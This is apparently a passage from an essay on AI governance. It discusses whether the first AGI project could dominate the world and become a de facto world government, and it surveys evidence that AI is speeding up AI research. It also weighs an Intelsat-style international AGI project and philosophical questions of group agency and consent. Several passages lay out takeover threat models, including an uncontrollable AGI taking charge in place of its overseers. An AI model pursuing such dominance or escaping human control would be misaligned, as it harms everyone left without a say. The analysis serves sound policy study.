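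The two countries' armed forces also talk more than they used to. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) describes working groups on crisis communication and unsafe encounters that met in November. But a memorandum on preventing military accidents was still unfinished in early December, partly because American officials disagreed about it. Trump and Xi were due to meet within days, for the fourth time in 2026.

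The White House has an AI accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said that the companies would hire outside auditors by the end of the year and aim to have independent committees of their boards review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Outside auditors could give rivals better information about one another's safety measures if they published their findings. The accord does not bind Chinese companies, and Trump has ruled out a wider authority for now. VOA reports that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen.

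Some developers want to go further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to outside evaluators without waiting for others. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed about pacing and promised to match that commitment. VOA reports that in November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that people could lose control of superintelligence and wrote that researchers would have to depart from the "default path".

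A company can halt its own work in a day, but governments may need years to agree on a treaty. A company that stops alone may lose its lead, however, and Amodei's second and third steps depend on competitors and governments that have not agreed to them. Competition law in the United States and Europe also restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products, so companies that wanted to slow down together might first need government permission.

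## Whether the first advanced AI project could become the world-level agent

In *AGI and World Government* (2026), a short note from the research organisation Forethought, William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar argue that the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) could turn into a world government without anyone founding one. States could then end up living under a world-level agent they never agreed to create. By AGI, MacAskill means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than human experts can.

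### From a project's board to a world government

The argument has four steps:

1. Someone must decide what the AGI obeys. The obvious candidate is the project's governing board, which would have the final say wherever the system's written principles were unclear, and could rewrite them.
2. AGI could do AI research, so it might soon lead to superintelligence, which the same board would control.
3. Superintelligence could put the project so far ahead that it could dominate the world unless others stopped it quickly.
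4. The board would then decide what happened to everyone else.

MacAskill and Hadshar imagine such a project automating more than 99 per cent of the economy, raising an army very fast, disarming other countries without bloodshed and preventing anyone else from building superintelligence. It might give its power away, for instance by publishing the model, but only if it chose to. Bostrom's term "singleton" fits this project better than "state". It would not be a state in Weber's sense, because MacAskill and Hadshar give no reason why people would regard its board's power as legitimate.

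The two authors become less confident as the argument goes on:

| Assumption | How firmly they hold it |
|---|---|
| People can make AGI do what they want | They take it for granted here |
| The board has the final say over the AGI | They expect it by default |
| AI capabilities rise in a rapid, self-reinforcing way | "Fairly likely" |
| The rise is very fast, lasts long and stays within one project | They cannot rule it out |
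| The project could then dominate the world | Plausible but speculative |
| Nobody stops it in time | It depends on who runs the project |

If people cannot make AGI do what they want, the AGI might end up in charge instead of the board. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* accepts that this risk might increase if AI can build its own successors.

MacAskill and Hadshar think a private company is the least likely to become a world government, because its home country's government starts with far more force and can monitor the company and take it over. Other countries could still restrain a single government's project by threatening war or withholding chipmaking equipment. A group of governments would be harder to stop, since it could include the whole chip supply chain and leave fewer rivals outside.

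Most of the leading AI developers today are companies, which makes it less likely that the first advanced AI project will become the world-level agent. But MacAskill and Hadshar expect the relevant government to intervene as AGI approaches and hastily set up its own project.

### Whether AI research is speeding itself up

The assumption about speed is the easiest to check, because developers already use AI in their research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask under what conditions AI progress would keep accelerating even if developers added no researchers or computing power.

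Better methods let developers build a more capable system with the same amount of computing, and a more capable system helps them find better methods. But improvements also get harder to find. The economists roughly estimate that research effort and the efficiency of AI methods have both tripled each year, so effort has to grow as fast as efficiency to keep the pace steady. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. Improving methods by about 15 per cent raises a system's score by one point, so progress accelerates by itself only if each extra point makes research more than about 15 per cent more productive.

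Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain in engineers' productivity has been about 9 per cent a point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster, but Anthropic's staff have since reported that it makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, because 1.09 to the power of 16 is about 4. Reaching the threshold would require about a ninefold gain over the same 16 points, and the economists think even fourfold is very likely too high.

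However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last 8 points, each added about 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. If the true gain was only twofold, each of those points added about 9 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is probably increasing. In a July 2026 note for METR, two of them called their calibration a loose first draft and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

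METR has since spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, using confidential research, interviews and data on unreleased models. It reported in November that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*, a Romanian news report by Știrile ProTV. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the increase to AI, though it called this figure uncertain. That would mean AI added roughly 0.7 years of progress, at the earlier pace, to each year. METR found no conclusive evidence of major obstacles in the coming year, but found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the essential stages of training.

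Outsiders cannot check the estimate. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic commissioned the study, redacted the most useful evidence and was about to sell shares to the public. Even if the estimate is right, research could become twice as fast and then stay at that speed, with each later improvement in AI adding less than the one before.

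OpenAI published its own figures on 18 November. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), its AI agents succeeded at an estimated 46 per cent of research tasks of two to four hours in October, up from 23 per cent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. Without help, the agents completed 79 per cent of assignments to monitor training runs, but only 25 per cent of those to write code for the systems that run finished models.

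Most of the important ideas at OpenAI still come from people. The researchers responsible for the first stage of training credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage for long.

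*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen 2026) surveys the published experiments and finds that AI systems can get better at improving themselves in limited settings, but that nobody has yet shown this to accelerate reliably. AI therefore seems to be speeding up AI research, but there is no good evidence yet that the process can sustain itself. MacAskill and Hadshar say they cannot rule out a very fast rise, and that still seems reasonable.

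### How far ahead one project could get

Even a self-sustaining acceleration in AI progress might not produce a world government. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that improve AI methods from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. AI could become superb at programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, while improving slowly at messier work. A project with such AI might be able to break into other governments' computers but still be unable to govern a country.

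The acceleration could also end. Software that is already half as efficient as it can be can at most double its efficiency. Developers may also need more computing power to test new ideas, which would make them depend on chip makers, electricity suppliers and local authorities. At least 20 American data centre projects fell through in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition.

Faster research would still magnify any lead. Suppose a rival is three months behind. If research moves at 1.9 times its old pace, the leader is ahead by nearly six months of progress at the old pace. At 40 times, the leader is ahead by ten years of it. Cunningham and colleagues similarly warn that a small gap in technical skill could become a large gap in power.

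This calculation assumes that the rival stays three months behind, but the rival might catch up by stealing the leader's model or copying its methods. Anthropic and OpenAI both report that AI is doing more of their research, so this advantage doesn't seem to be exclusive to either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models several research groups that share their improvements, and finds that the field can amplify its own progress even if no single group can. In that case, AI could advance very quickly without any one project dominating the rest.

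### An Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill takes seriously the possibility that the first advanced AI project could become the world-level agent, and he proposes who should govern it. His plan, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), follows the example of Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Governments founded Intelsat in 1964 under temporary rules that gave an American company, Comsat, most of the votes. The permanent rules, which took effect in 1973, capped any member's vote at 40 per cent.

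The AGI project would have nine founding members. Five of them (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence with one another, and the others (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) are important to the chip supply chain. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of this group to make it easier for China to join later. Members' votes would depend on their share of the project's equity:

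| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing | 10% |
| Later members, including companies | 23% |

Companies could buy equity but could not vote. Members could not train a model with more than 10²⁷ calculations without the project's approval, a limit a thousand times higher than the one the MIRI researchers propose. Non-members that also kept to this limit and did not attack members would be in good standing, and would get a share of the profits, access to some of the project's AI and a promise that nobody would use it to violate their sovereignty. The project would cut the remaining non-members off from trade in AI.

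Most decisions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. The major decisions, which it would have to share, include:

- which company builds the AGI
- limits on the principles the AGI follows, for example that it must not be loyal to one country or person
- when to deploy a model or publish it
- whom to exclude from membership
- how to enforce the rules and when to change the treaty.

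Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues that giving other countries real influence over only a few decisions makes the United States more likely to accept the plan and the project less likely to get stuck in bureaucracy.

MacAskill's summary and his draft treaty both require two thirds of the votes for a major decision, but only the summary also requires the consent of two thirds of the founders. If companies bought all of the last 23 per cent and only governments' shares counted, the United States would have at least 52 of the 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent. It could then make even major decisions alone under the draft treaty. Under the summary's rule, it would always need the consent of at least five of the other eight founders.

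The plan also includes physical safeguards against an American takeover. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country could shut all of them down. The project would encrypt the model and divide it among the founders, so that two thirds of them would have to agree to unlock it. MacAskill is unsure whether this is technically feasible. These safeguards resemble the several keys that Deudney wants for nuclear weapons, but a copied model is much easier to hide than a warhead. If the United States secretly made one usable copy, its partners' ability to shut down the data centres would no longer protect them.

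### MacAskill's doubts

MacAskill compares his project with three alternatives:

| Alternative | What his project might do better | What it might do worse |
|---|---|---|
| A project run by the US government | Limit any one country's power; have more legitimacy; gain a larger lead, and so more time to pause | Move slowly; make poor decisions; keep secrets less well |
| Regulated private companies | Reduce racing; protect the model from theft | Concentrate power; discourage innovation |
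| A United Nations project | Win American support; concede less to authoritarian governments; avoid deadlock in the Security Council | Have less legitimacy; be less likely to include China |

He tentatively thinks his project is the best option that governments might accept. He worries mainly that nobody has tried such an arrangement, that its decisions might be worse, and that it could concentrate power more than well-regulated companies would. He expects many of the details to be wrong. Forethought does not plan to continue this line of research.

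He admits that the choice of founders is unjust to most of the world. The nine countries have only about 9 per cent of the world's population. India has nearly 18 per cent, but it would get less than 1 per cent of the equity from the share reserved for countries in good standing. A country would need more than 1 per cent of the investment to have a representative on the board.

MacAskill and Hadshar defend a coalition of democracies mainly on the grounds that the United States would not give up enough power for a global democracy. They also cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people approved of rule by a strong leader or the armed forces, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join a multilateral project. A coalition could resist a member that became authoritarian, but this would be hardest if that member were the United States, which would have most of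 the votes.

Their most debatable argument is that replacing one ruler with a hundred million voters multiplies the number of people represented by a hundred million, while going from hundreds of millions to everyone multiplies it by only about ten. This is a reasonable point about the variety of moral views represented in a government, since a few hundred million people hold most of the views there are. But it does not give the coalition authority over the people it leaves out, because people without a vote have not agreed to anything, however many others have voted.

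### Whether humanity would be acting

The project could easily be a group agent, because its board would have goals, form judgements and direct people and machines to act on them. List argues that group agents are a kind of AI system, with people instead of electronics as the hardware. But he also points out that people make up a group agent, whereas they usually only cause an AI system to exist. A parliament cannot act unless some of its members do, while an AI system may keep working with little or no human input. The more the board left to its AI, the harder it would be to call the results the board's decisions, let alone humanity's.

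List thinks that people share responsibility for what a group does only if they carry out its actions, authorise them or help to design the group. Most people would have none of these roles in the AGI project. A farmer in Kenya, for example, would have no more responsibility for its decisions than she now has for those of a foreign company.

The project might also escape responsibility. When the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise sank in 1987, killing almost 200 people, an inquiry found carelessness throughout the company that ran it, but the courts never held anyone adequately responsible. List proposes licensing powerful organisations and AI systems only if they, or at least the AI systems' legal representatives, are fit to be held responsible. They would need to be able to judge right from wrong, get the information they need and control what they do. The proposal assumes that regulators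 are strong enough to refuse a licence, so it would have to be applied before the project became more powerful than the regulators.

In *The Handover*, Runciman (2023) also treats states and companies as artificial agents. He starts from Hobbes's description of the state as an "artificial man" and compares the state to a machine built out of people. On his reading, a state can act on a superhuman scale but is no cleverer than its members, and Hobbes wanted it to work even if a fool was in charge. An AGI project that dominated the world would combine this scale of action with superhuman intelligence.

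Runciman also distinguishes a group's strength from its ability to decide. The migrant workers who built the stadiums for the 2022 World Cup in Qatar supplied the strength, while architects and others made the decisions. If the board of an AGI project ran the world, most people would at best be like those workers, carrying out decisions made by others.

People might not even be needed as builders. Runciman observes that states and companies have always depended on people to some extent, but that thinking machines may change this. According to Pettit, a group can act only if its members go along with it. If machines did the project's work and fighting, the project could act without most people's cooperation, and those people would be its subjects but not its members.

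The project might use its power well and still have no authority to act in everyone's name. Someone who pays off a stranger's debts has helped him but has not become his representative. To have that authority, the project would need people's consent, and they would have to be able to refuse.

MacAskill's draft treaty creates an opportunity for this by requiring members to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of building AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. Intelsat's members won their limit on American votes in a similar renegotiation. But the United States still needed other countries then, because a global telephone network is of little use unless other countries connect to it. After a rapid rise in AI capabilities, the project might not need anything from other countries, in which case their refusal would make no difference. They would have a better chance of getting acceptable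 terms before anyone builds AGI, while they can still withhold chips, money and researchers.
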